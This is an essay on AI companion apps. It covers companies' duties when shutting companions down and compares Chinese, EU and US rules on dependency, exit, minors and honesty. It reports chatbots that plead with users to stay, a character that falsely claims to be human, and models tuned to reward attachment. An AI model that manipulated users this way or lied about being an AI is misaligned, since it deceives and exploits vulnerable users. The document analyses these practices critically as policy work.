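Voinea and colleagues argue that a company is more responsible for the effects of its AI's conversations than a novelist is for the effects of a novel, even though users write half of every conversation. Their argument starts from a modest duty of care, under which people should take reasonable steps to prevent harm they can foresee and control. A novelist can do little once a book is out. After newspapers and critics linked *The Sorrows of Young Werther* to suicides, Goethe could not alter the copies people already owned or see who was reading them.

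Makers of online games have more control. Riot Games used data on players' behaviour to find and discourage abuse in *League of Legends*. A chatbot company can go further, because it can monitor individual conversations as they happen, intervene in them and keep changing the product. It can't predict which users will become dependent or what a chatbot will say to them, but it can foresee that some users will become dependent. Voinea and colleagues think this is enough to make the company responsible for reducing the risk.

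They conclude that companies should look for harmful patterns after release, update their safeguards and submit to outside audits. If a chatbot keeps causing grave harm despite serious efforts to fix it, the company may have to withdraw it. This part of the argument is persuasive, and it applies even to harmful habits that emerged unintentionally in training.

Their example of a company using its control is the 2023 change to Replika, which they say followed reports that its chatbots had sexually harassed users. Those reports would have been an excellent reason to act, as would the Italian regulator's concern for minors, but the change also distressed adults who had wanted the role play. Because the control that lets a company protect one user also lets it take away another user's partner, its duty of care should cover both whether and how it makes a change.

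To detect dependence from users' conversations, a company must analyse things that many of them have told nobody else. Choosing not to monitor them doesn't remove the company's responsibility, but privacy is a good reason to analyse less. The company could track how long and how often people talk, and ask them directly about the rest.

The argument also applies less to companies that give up control, because a company's responsibility comes from its control. If a company publishes a model and a user runs her companion on her own computer, the company cannot read the conversations or change the character, so its position is closer to the novelist's. Her companion is also safe from the company's updates and bankruptcy, which can easily change or end a companion that the company controls.

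### What companies owe attached users

The easiest duty for companies to meet is giving notice. Vidler and Middleweek want companies to consult users before altering features that matter to a relationship, warn them of the change and help with the transition. Soulmate's users had a few days' notice, which was better than none, and GPT-4o's users had about two weeks. The company should give the notice itself, in plain words, because a companion that announces its own death may frighten the user or lead her to try to save it. Companies should fix urgent safety problems, such as a chatbot encouraging self-harm, the same day and explain the change afterward.

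It is less clear that companies have a duty to make changes gradually. A gradual change could give users time to build other habits, but it could also prolong their distress. If the company didn't announce the change, a user might think her companion was slowly losing interest. None of the studies of these changes compares a gradual ending with a sudden one, so companies should probably let users choose between the two when possible.

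Users should also be able to take their history with them. When ByteDance switched off the user-made characters in its chatbot Doubao in July 2026, it kept the data for three months, according to *当一家 AI 陪伴公司死去* (2026), from the Chinese technology site 爱范儿. The article explains that a transcript isn't enough to preserve a companion, because how a character responds depends on its written description, the underlying model, the memory system and the safety rules together. An export should therefore include the description and the stored memories, in a format that other apps can read.

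Even that would sometimes make grief worse, since a near-copy can be more upsetting than no copy at all. But users are the best judges of whether to open the file. They should also be able to have their conversations deleted, which matters most when a company is up for sale. KQED's *Your Chatbot Just Went Bankrupt. What Happens Now to Your User Data?* (2026) raised the question of what would happen to Character.AI users' private conversations in that case.

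Support is the easiest duty to perform badly. Character.AI's bankruptcy announcement linked to a page of resources. ByteDance directed its users to another of its apps for building characters, but Li said it was not the same. A replacement may comfort some people, but it also keeps them as customers. A company ending a bond should at least tell users where they can talk to a person.

A failing company may be unable to do any of this. Character.AI still had about 12 million monthly users and was losing $8 million to $9 million a month, according to 爱范儿, and subscriptions kept renewing while the company looked for a buyer. Knox and colleagues therefore recommend that companies publish a closure plan when they launch a product, possibly backed by insurance. The amount a company sets aside should depend on what it sells. A company that advertises its app as a lifelong partner should set aside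 more, because it has invited people to rely on the app. If some users come to love a writing assistant, the company owes them notice and a data export, but probably not a fund.

The four duties concern how a company shuts down a companion, and none requires it to keep one running indefinitely. They might still lock users in, because the more secure a companion seems, the more of their lives users may build around it. A duty to preserve every companion would oblige companies to maintain bonds that some users would be better off without. It would also make unsafe models harder to withdraw, and only the largest companies could afford it.

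Some versions of these duties would still favour the company. When OpenAI brought GPT-4o back, it gave attached users time to adjust, but only if they paid for a subscription. Knox and colleagues suggest moving a companion intact to a newer system, which spares users a loss but ties them to the same firm unless they can also move it elsewhere. An export that rival apps can read makes leaving easier. The plan for closure should also cover users who want to leave while the product is thriving. They need what Mike needed when Soulmate closed, including time to say goodbye and a copy of their conversations. They also need a companion that doesn't try to stop them from leaving.

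## Which design limits follow

At a minimum, the maker of an AI companion should let users leave, and Chinese law already requires this. Other design limits are harder to justify or define. Legislatures in China, the European Union and the United States have tried to write some of them into law, mostly since 2025, and a few AI companies have written their own.

### Rules in force and proposed

The broadest rule is Article 5 of the EU's AI Act, which is probably also the hardest to use against a companion app. Since February 2025, it has banned AI systems that use purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques, but only if these materially distort someone's behaviour and cause significant harm or are reasonably likely to. It also bans exploiting vulnerabilities due to a person's age, disability or social or economic situation. A single plea that keeps a user talking for another minute rarely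 does significant harm, and the combined harm of many such pleas would be hard to prove. *Risks and Rights in Artificial Companionship* (2026), by the European consumer organisation BEUC, calls the Act's safeguards "feeble". Goutbeek (2026), of the European Policy Centre, also finds existing EU law insufficient and makes proposals for the planned Digital Fairness Act.

On 17 September 2026 the European Commission proposed a rule on emotional attachment to AI. Article 14 of the KIDS Act would apply to AI companions and general chatbots that minors can use, and their makers would have to avoid features that simulate relationships in ways "likely to create emotional dependencies" (Roeingh, 2026, *Europe Wants to Regulate AI Friends. But How Do You Curb Dependency?*).

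China's Interim Measures go further and protect adults too. They forbid providers from catering excessively to users, inducing emotional dependency, or using emotional manipulation to lead people into unreasonable decisions (Latham & Watkins, *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services*, 2026).

American states have mostly legislated on disclosure, minors and suicide. Tobey, Carr and Atleson (2026), in *What 12 State 'Companion Bot' Laws Demand of AI Providers*, count twelve state laws, three already in force. California has since added duties for companions available to children, according to Ashurst Perkins Coie's *Chatbot rules continue to evolve in California and Colorado*. New York followed with wider restrictions in October, according to ABC News' *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids* (2026).

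| Rule | Status in December 2026 | Whom it protects | Main terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 5 | In force | Everyone | No manipulation or exploitation that causes significant harm |
| EU KIDS Act, Article 14 | Proposed | Under-18s | No features likely to create emotional dependencies; limits on memory |
| China's Interim Measures | In force since 15 July 2026 | Everyone, with extra rules for minors and the elderly | No inducing dependency; free exit; no virtual partners for minors |
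| California SB 243 | In force | Everyone, with extra rules for known minors | Disclosure, suicide protocol, reminders to take breaks |
| California's later rules | Enacted | Children | Risk assessments, age assurance, settings only a parent can change |
| New York's October 2026 rules | Enacted | Children | Ban on certain chatbot behaviours |
| Companion laws in New York and Hawaii | In force | Varies | Disclosure, crisis protocols, safeguards for minors |
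| Companion laws in nine other states | Take effect in 2027 | Varies | Similar themes, with different details |
| Two US Senate bills | Proposed | Minors | Safety by design and audits; parental consent |

The laws also differ in which products they cover. China's rules apply to "sustained emotional interaction", according to Xinhua's *China introduces rules to rein in AI companion bots* (2026), and exclude work assistants and educational tools. The KIDS Act would put the same duties on companions and general chatbots. Covering general chatbots matters because many more people confide in general assistants than in companion apps. NPR's *How Google is drafting AI chatbot laws around the country* (2026) reports that technology companies have tried to write state rules that exempt some of their key products.

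It would be better for a law to depend on what a product does than on how the company describes it, which encourages the company to change the description. Beijing Review's *New rules to reduce emotional dependency on AI* (2026) describes Chen Xiulan, a 78-year-old retired teacher who has spoken to her smart speaker every day for two years and thanks it for the weather forecast. Her habit doesn't make the speaker a companion, but an assistant that remembers a user's troubles, says it missed them and starts conversations is one, even if the company sells it for writing emails.

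### Leaving without obstruction

Users must be able to withdraw their consent, and a companion that pleads with them to stay benefits the company by making withdrawal unpleasant. Articles 19 and 20 of the Chinese Measures require providers to offer convenient ways to exit, such as a button, voice command or keyword. When a user asks to leave, the provider must stop the service promptly and not obstruct the exit by continuing the interaction.

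This wording is better than a ban on guilt or pleading because it also covers the promise of "one more thing", which continues the interaction without guilt and kept people longest in the farewell experiments. Regulators could also enforce the rule cheaply by repeating De Freitas and colleagues' audit of goodbyes every month.

A rule that a companion must stop when the user says goodbye needs an exception, because some goodbyes are dangerous. A user who writes "goodbye, and thank you for everything" at two in the morning may be going to bed or may be planning to kill herself, and if she is planning suicide, a companion that simply ended the chat would fail her. The Chinese Measures separately require providers to intervene when they detect a threat to life. The reply should give the number of a crisis line and come in the company's plain voice, because a character who begs her to stay would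 be using the same method as the sales tactic.

A company could abuse the exception by making its companion express worry about anyone who leaves after a bad day. An auditor could look for this by checking how often the safety reply appears after ordinary farewells.

Some adults want an AI character, such as a jealous vampire, that protests when they leave. A product can offer this without weakening the rule if users turn on the protests themselves and a plain exit button always lets them leave without one.

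The fines in China are small. A company that refuses to correct a violation faces a fine of about $1,500 to $15,000, rising to $30,000 if it endangered someone's life or health with harmful results. Linky AI earned far more than that from in-app purchases in a single month. The authorities can also order a company to stop providing the service, which is presumably the threat companies take seriously.

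### No false claims of humanity or need

If a user thinks her AI companion is a person, or that it suffers when she is out, her attachment and her consent both rest on a mistake. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025) addresses the first mistake by requiring a notice that the chatbot is not human. Skadden's *New California 'Companion Chatbot' Law* (2025) explains that the duty applies where a reasonable person would otherwise think the chatbot was human. The law gives no guidance on applying that test, so Skadden suggests that companies give the notice even if they think most users already know.

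A character can contradict a platform's notice. When Phillips asked a time-travelling character on Character.AI in November 2026 whether it was human, it answered, "Yes, I am. Why do you ask?" The platform's general warning about its characters may well satisfy the Californian test despite such answers.

Under Anthropic's constitution, which sets out how the company's Claude models should behave, Claude must never deny being an AI to someone who sincerely wants to know, even while playing a persona. The word "sincerely" leaves room for fiction, where a detective may ask an android the same question. But software can't always distinguish a sincere question from one that is part of the story. In doubtful cases, the companion should give a short, true answer and let the user return to the story. This will sometimes spoil a scene unnecessarily, but staying in character may deceive someone who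 is confused.

Regular reminders protect users much less than they seem to. The Chinese rules require pop-ups telling users who show signs of excessive dependence that the content is AI-generated. Many attached users already know this, as Replika's did, so reminders help only the few who are confused and may irritate everyone else.

Claims of need are harder to regulate, and SB 243 does not address them. A workable rule would bar a companion from claiming to need the user, or to suffer without her, when she is deciding whether to leave, pay or spend time with other people. The rule could apply even if nobody knows whether AI systems feel anything and so nobody can show that such a claim is false. If a company keeps the line "I'm so lonely without you" because it brings users back, the line is not evidence that the companion is lonely, and the company should not present it as a report of the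 companion's feelings.

A better objection is that caring for a character may be good for people, as Li's explanation of the texting trial implies. The rule allows some of this. A character can be nervous about an audition and grateful for advice, as long as it doesn't become more nervous when the user starts to end the conversation.

### Attachment as a training target

Lists of forbidden phrases only cover what someone has already thought of. A company that trains its model to bring people back may end up with tactics that no list includes, so it makes sense to limit what the model is trained to do as well as how it behaves.

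Suppose a company scores each reply in training by

r = s + βe

where s is how highly users rate the reply, e is the predicted chance that they return tomorrow, and β sets how much returning counts. A ban on training for attachment would set β to zero. But users also rate warm replies more highly. If s = q + γw, where q is the quality of the help and w is its warmth, training on ratings alone will still make the model warmer whenever γ is above zero. Ratings from first conversations probably make γ too large, since the appeal of warmth faded during the trial by Kirk and colleagues.

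Lawmakers have come close to this limit several times. Hong Kong China News Agency's *中國施行AI擬人互動服務管理辦法* (2026) reports that China's rules forbid providers from making it a goal of the service to replace social contact, control users' minds or induce dependence. According to a California Senate analysis, an early version of SB 243 would have targeted methods by requiring operators to take reasonable steps to stop companions from giving rewards at unpredictable intervals or encouraging more use. A California Assembly analysis from July 2025 still describes a duty to prevent "engagement-maximizing strategies that manipulate users emotionally", but the enacted law contains no such duty. Article 14 of the KIDS Act does not expressly address training. Roeingh considers this a gap because how developers train a model can make it agreeable and human-like.

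Company rules cover this more fully than most laws do. Under Anthropic's constitution, Claude should not foster engagement or reliance that isn't in a person's genuine interest, but reliance the person would endorse on reflection is acceptable. Claude may give emotional support, but should also care whether the user has other sources of it. The endorsement standard is close to Gordon's test for whether a feeling is someone's own, and it has the same weakness, since a contented but isolated user might sincerely endorse her reliance.

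OpenAI took a more general approach when it reorganised its Model Spec, the equivalent document for its own models, in October 2026. The new version lists five values, including human agency and care. Under it, models should serve what people value, and people's instructions are ordinarily the clearest signal of that. But if a user tells ChatGPT to be her boyfriend, that instruction may not be a good guide to what she values. A capable model might handle such cases better by using its judgment than by following a fixed rule. However, outsiders can't count failures to show enough care as they can count violations of a specific rule, because what counts as enough is open to argument.

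Both documents describe how a model should behave, and each company can change its own without anyone's permission. A product team could also undo much of the documents' effect by choosing a model version because it raised the number of daily users.

The limit should let companies measure attachment but not reward it. Companies can fairly point out that people return to things that are good for them, and a firm that never checked whether users came back would have trouble telling a helpful product from a useless one. If a new version is more relationship-seeking, its maker should have to show what users gain. Regulators needn't rely on the company's own comparison of its models, because outsiders can rate them, as Kirk and colleagues did.

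*人工智能拟人化互动服务管理新规施行* (郭, 2026) quotes Chen Liang, who heads a law school for AI in Chongqing, as saying that the Chinese rules will push companies away from extreme immersion and "stickiness" toward healthier products. The closures that followed the rules suggest that some companies preferred to leave the market.

### Control over warmth and memory

Adults who can make a companion less affectionate, or delete the information it stores about them, don't have to accept every feature to keep the character. Article 16 of the Chinese Measures gives users part of this control by letting them copy and delete their chat history. It also requires providers to get separate consent before training a model on sensitive personal information from users' conversations. Neither the Measures nor SB 243 gives adults control over how affectionate a companion is.

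A company could use controls as an excuse by shipping a very affectionate companion and saying that users chose it because they could have changed the settings. The company should be as responsible for the default as if users couldn't change it, and its updates shouldn't override the settings users choose.

A cold default has drawbacks too, because a caring manner reduces loneliness more than a formal one. Someone who downloads a companion app on a bad night probably won't look for the warmth setting first. So a reasonable default for adults would respond kindly to distress but leave romance and unprompted messages off until the user asks for them.

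### When memory reveals a crisis

Two good aims conflict in the design of a chatbot's memory. Roeingh imagines an AI companion that remembers a child was lonely yesterday, says it missed her and promises always to be there. No single message is harmful, but over months she may come to rely on the companion and neglect her friends. Article 14(1)(b) of the KIDS Act would stop chatbots, by default, from using a minor's earlier conversations in later ones. The proposal's stated reasons are that persistent memory accumulates sensitive information and can reinforce harmful patterns.

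Suppose that Ellie, who is 15, tells her AI companion on Monday that she wants to die. On Tuesday she mentions only that she has given her guitar to a friend. This would seem merely generous if the companion could not draw on Monday's conversation, which makes it alarming. The Commission anticipated such cases and made an exception where reusing earlier conversations is necessary for safety.

The exception is hard to apply because a company can't know which remarks will matter later. It has to scan everything and keep some of it. If it keeps everything in the name of safety, the limit on memory does little to protect Ellie's privacy.

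Engineers could reduce the conflict by separating two kinds of memory. The companion would start each conversation afresh. A second system would look only for signs of danger and keep a brief record of them for a few weeks, and it could prompt the companion to respond carefully and offer help. The record would not include Ellie's dog's name or a private joke, so it could not make the companion seem closer to her. She might still find the companion strange, and even colder than one with no memory, if it forgot her guitar but seemed to know about her worst night.

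The response to an alarm matters as much as the memory. Future of Privacy Forum's *Understanding the New Wave of Chatbot Legislation* explains that SB 243 requires operators to refer users who express suicidal thoughts to crisis services and to publish their protocol. Chinese providers must collect the details of a guardian or emergency contact at registration and promptly contact that person if they detect a threat to life. This could save Ellie, but it could put her in more danger if the contact is her stepfather and she is afraid of him. Teenagers who learn that confiding triggers a call home may also stop confiding. The company should usually refer users to a crisis line first and call an adult when the danger is immediate. It should explain all this to Ellie before she starts.

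It is also uncertain how much the limit on memory would weaken attachment. Memory made little difference to most outcomes in the four-week trial, but a year of shared history might affect a child differently. On present evidence, protecting privacy is a stronger reason for the limit than preventing dependence.

A company can detect dependence without storing what users write. For example, it can see that someone's use has risen from twenty minutes a day to four hours.

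### Stricter defaults for minors

Companies cannot rely on minors to give valid consent. The Chinese rules set the clearest limits. They prohibit virtual partners and family members for users under 18, require a guardian's consent before children under 14 can use other human-like companions, and require a special mode with time limits for users identified as minors. Parents can see summaries of use, block particular characters and restrict spending.

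SB 243 is milder. AGORA's *California SB 243 (Companion Chatbots 2025)* (2025) reproduces its terms for minors, which require operators to tell them that they are talking to an AI and remind them at least every three hours to take a break. An earlier version would have required these reminders for all users. According to Bass, Berry & Sims, operators must also take measures to prevent chatbots from producing sexually explicit images or directly telling minors to engage in sexual conduct. These terms would still allow a chatbot to carry on a romance with a minor if its messages were affectionate but not sexual.

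These duties apply only when the operator knows that the user is a minor, which gives companies a reason not to find out. The KIDS Act's protections, by contrast, would apply unless the provider has established that the user is over 18 (Galissaire, 2026, *Where Does the KIDS Act Fit in the EU's Digital Rulebook?*). Every adult who wanted the full product would have to pass an age check. Linking people's identities to their most candid conversations is a serious drawback, even if a well-designed check reveals only that the user is an adult.

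Ambrose (2026), in *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn't) Address Chatbot Safety for Children*, for the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, opposes age verification and blanket bans because she thinks they failed for social media and could cut children off from useful tools. She prefers transparency, targeted safeguards and parental controls. The case for parental controls assumes that parents know how their children use AI, but a YouGov survey of 970 French 11- to 17-year-olds and 1,138 parents gives some reason to doubt this. In the survey, reported by Galissaire (2026) in *What Teenagers' AI Use Reveals About the EU Kids Act*, 40% of children aged 11 and 12 said they used general-purpose AI at least weekly, but only 26% of parents thought so. Only 32% of parents felt they had enough support in guiding their children's use.

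Galissaire also finds it odd that the Commission's proposal would generally bar children under 13 from holding a social media account but let them use an AI companion if a parent enabled and controlled it. In the survey, 16% of 11- and 12-year-olds already used companions regularly, and 14% of those who used generative AI confided in it. There may be good reasons to treat the two products differently, but she thinks those reasons should rest on evidence.

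The best approach is probably to remove the bonding features rather than bar children from chatbots. Ellie could keep a chatbot that explains photosynthesis kindly and listens when she has had a bad day, but doesn't say it loves her. The European commissioner Henna Virkkunen described a similar aim, saying that chatbots could no longer play "human friends" to minors, according to Euractiv's *L'EU Kids Act vise les chatbots IA trop amicaux* (2026).

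Some teenagers would lose a real benefit under these limits. A boy with a severe stammer might practise conversation with a character he has grown fond of, and a chatbot whose memory of him is erased every night is a poor substitute. He may also switch to an unregulated app that doesn't check his age. These problems don't justify letting a company sell romance to 14-year-olds, but they are reasons to keep the permitted chatbots good enough that teenagers use them.

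### Testing for dependence over time

Each of the other limits rests partly on a guess about what makes people dependent. Since the harm may take months to appear, a company can't rule it out by checking individual replies before release.

China requires a safety assessment before launch and another when a service reaches one million registered users or 100,000 monthly active users. The assessment must cover how long people use the service, their ages, and the provisions for minors and the elderly. The KIDS Act would require an assessment before release and monitoring afterwards, but would exempt micro and small enterprises from the monitoring. A tiny firm can run a very popular companion, so China's user-based thresholds make more sense here. California will collect annual reports from July 2027, but these go to its suicide prevention office and include the number of crisis referrals, which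 would not show whether a user had slowly stopped seeing her friends.

Roeingh asks how a provider can test for a boundary that nobody has defined. A provider could begin with what people say about their own use. In the French survey, 59% of teenagers who used AI companions said they spent more time on them than they would like, compared with 45% for general-purpose AI. Galissaire warns that this is not a diagnosis of addiction. But the answers indicate whether people use AI more than they want to, which can't be learned from hours of use alone.

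Because a single measure can mislead, a useful test would remove one feature for a random group of users and track how much they want to use the product, how much they enjoy it and how much time they spend with other people for at least six months. For minors, the company should instead keep a feature off until evidence from adults and short, closely supervised studies gives some reason to think it is safe. Exposing thousands of children to a suspected harm to measure it would be hard to defend.

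Companies will be tempted to choose the measures they do well on. Belli, who co-founded Twitter's team for machine learning ethics, saw social media firms open their data to outside researchers around 2017 (*AI Chatbots Need the Guardrails Social Media Never Got*, 2026). No law required this access, so the companies could withdraw it at any time. The U.S. Senate's *SAFE KIDS Act* (2026), a bill still before Congress, would require independent audits of AI systems that children use.

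Audit results should also determine which features a company can keep. If an audit finds that people who receive daily "I miss you" messages see their friends less than people who don't, the company should have to drop the messages, even if they raise revenue. If the results are unclear, as most have been so far, it seems fair to let adults keep a feature they chose but not to offer it to minors.

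### One companion for an adult and a 15-year-old

Theo, the companion app that Nora downloaded after her divorce, has a memory, messages her every day and offers a romantic mode. Ellie, who is 15, wants the same app. The table applies the six limits to both Nora and Ellie.

| Feature | Nora, 34 | Ellie, 15 |
|---|---|---|
| Memory | On if she chooses, in a list she can read and edit; never used to time an offer | Off between conversations, apart from a separate safety record |
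| Daily messages | Off until she asks for them, at an hour she sets | Off, except reminders she writes herself |
| Romantic mode | Available as a separate choice | Unavailable |
| Saying goodbye | Theo says goodbye | Theo says goodbye |
| Asking if Theo is real | A true answer, even during a romance | A true answer, with regular reminders |
| Tuning | Theo's maker doesn't reward attachment | The same, and it removes features that imitate a friend's need |
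| Testing | Results published for lonely users as well as the average | Separate results, and features stay off until there is evidence of safety |

Nora loses very little under these limits. Theo, her AI companion, can still call her darling, remember her sister's wedding and ask about it afterwards, but he isn't allowed to sound hurt in the week her subscription expires. She can have a message at eight every morning if she asks for one, but Theo's maker can't respond to a drop in her app use by adding a second message at midnight.

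The limits make the product noticeably duller for Ellie. If she wants to talk on Wednesday about what made her cry on Tuesday, she has to explain it to Theo again. If her parents are kind and her friends answer their phones, she loses little. Otherwise, the limits take away some comfort to protect her from a risk that nobody has measured well in people her age.

The details would depend on the law where they live. China would allow Nora's romance, with a reminder every two hours if she seemed dependent, but not Ellie's. Ellie is over 14, so she would not need a guardian's consent for other kinds of companion. In California, SB 243 alone would allow Ellie a nonsexual romance with reminders to take breaks, but the newer rules add a risk assessment and settings that only a parent can change. In the EU, little beyond Article 5 currently addresses how Theo bonds with either of them. If the KIDS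 Act passes as proposed, a romantic mode for Ellie would almost certainly count as a feature likely to create emotional dependency.

Ellie's eighteenth birthday needs its own rule. Theo's maker should offer her the adult features one at a time, as it would to a new customer, and let her decide after a week or two. It shouldn't turn them all on at midnight and have Theo greet her with three years of stored feelings.

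### Feature limits, a duty of care or a ban

Rules about particular features go out of date. For example, a law that bans "I miss you" messages would not cover a companion that sighs. Some lawyers and campaigners therefore prefer a general duty of care, which would require companies to take reasonable steps to prevent harm and hold them liable if they don't.

Hong Wu of Oxford has proposed a duty of care for companion AI, summarised in Legal Theory Blog's *Wu on the Duty of Care for Companion AI* (2026). Wu argues that EU law, which protects individual rights and regulates products, is poorly suited to harm that develops through a relationship. Users may also become vulnerable only after they start using the product. Under Wu's proposal, providing a companion does not carry the same duties as being a doctor, but a "relational" duty arises when a user is in serious need. It falls mainly on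 the company that operates the app, with lesser duties on others. Judges would use the duty to interpret existing law, such as product safety standards. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *It's Time for Accountability* (2026) makes a more direct case for writing a duty of care into American law, because voluntary commitments have not been enough.

A duty of care would cover the sighing companion, as well as tuning and slow dependence, for which precise rules are hardest to write. It also puts the burden on the party that can see the data. But a duty of care is vague until courts have decided some cases, and by then people have been hurt. Companies that fear lawsuits may become cautious in ways that help nobody, such as having a companion recite a helpline number and end the conversation whenever a user sounds sad. Clear rules suit the exit and honesty about being an AI, where everyone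 can tell what compliance looks like, and a duty of care suits the rest.

A simple limit is to ban minors. The European Parliament has called for a minimum age of 16 for AI companions and social media, with access from 13 if parents consent (*Children should be at least 16 to access social media, say MEPs*). A U.S. Senate bill from Ted Cruz and three colleagues would instead leave chatbots open to minors but require family accounts for children and verifiable parental consent for teenagers. Xinhua cites a 2025 survey of more than 8,500 Chinese minors in which over 20% said they only wanted to chat with AI and not with real people. That figure explains the demand for a ban, although a teenager's answer could reflect temporary unhappiness.

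The ban's main advantage is that it doesn't require anyone to tell attachment from dependence. It fits products sold as romantic partners, which children have no pressing need for. Extending it to general chatbots would also take away homework help and a place to ask embarrassing questions. But most teenagers who confide in chatbots use general assistants, which a ban limited to apps labelled as companions would miss. China bans the intimate relationship rather than the whole technology, which seems the most sensible of the existing models, provided that someone checks what the assistants do.

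The liberal objection to protecting adults is that they didn't ask the state to look after them. Most of the limits withstand this objection. A right to leave without an argument, a true answer to a sincere question and a control over warmth give users more choice. The limits on tuning and the duty to test restrict the company, and no user chose Theo for his training objective. The objection is stronger against the Chinese rule on excessively catering to users. A woman might want a companion who agrees with her about everything, much as she might want a novel that flatters her, and it isn't clear why the government should refuse her one if she knows what it is.

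Some people in China who benefited from AI companions, such as Li Linlin, have already lost them. Xinhua reports that Doubao, Qwen and Yuanbao announced the suspension of their AI agent features around the time the rules took effect. The Measures require providers to give advance notice when they shut down a service, but did not order these suspensions. A firm facing a loosely worded ban on inducing dependence may still decide that closing a service is safer than disputing the ban's meaning, which hurts the users who were most attached.

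Lawmakers can reduce that harm by writing narrow rules where those are enough, giving companies time to change existing companions, and letting adults who are already attached to a character keep it while the company stops it from pleading with them to stay. After such a law takes effect, the autistic man who values his Kindroid companion should still have it and be able to log off without being pressured to stay.
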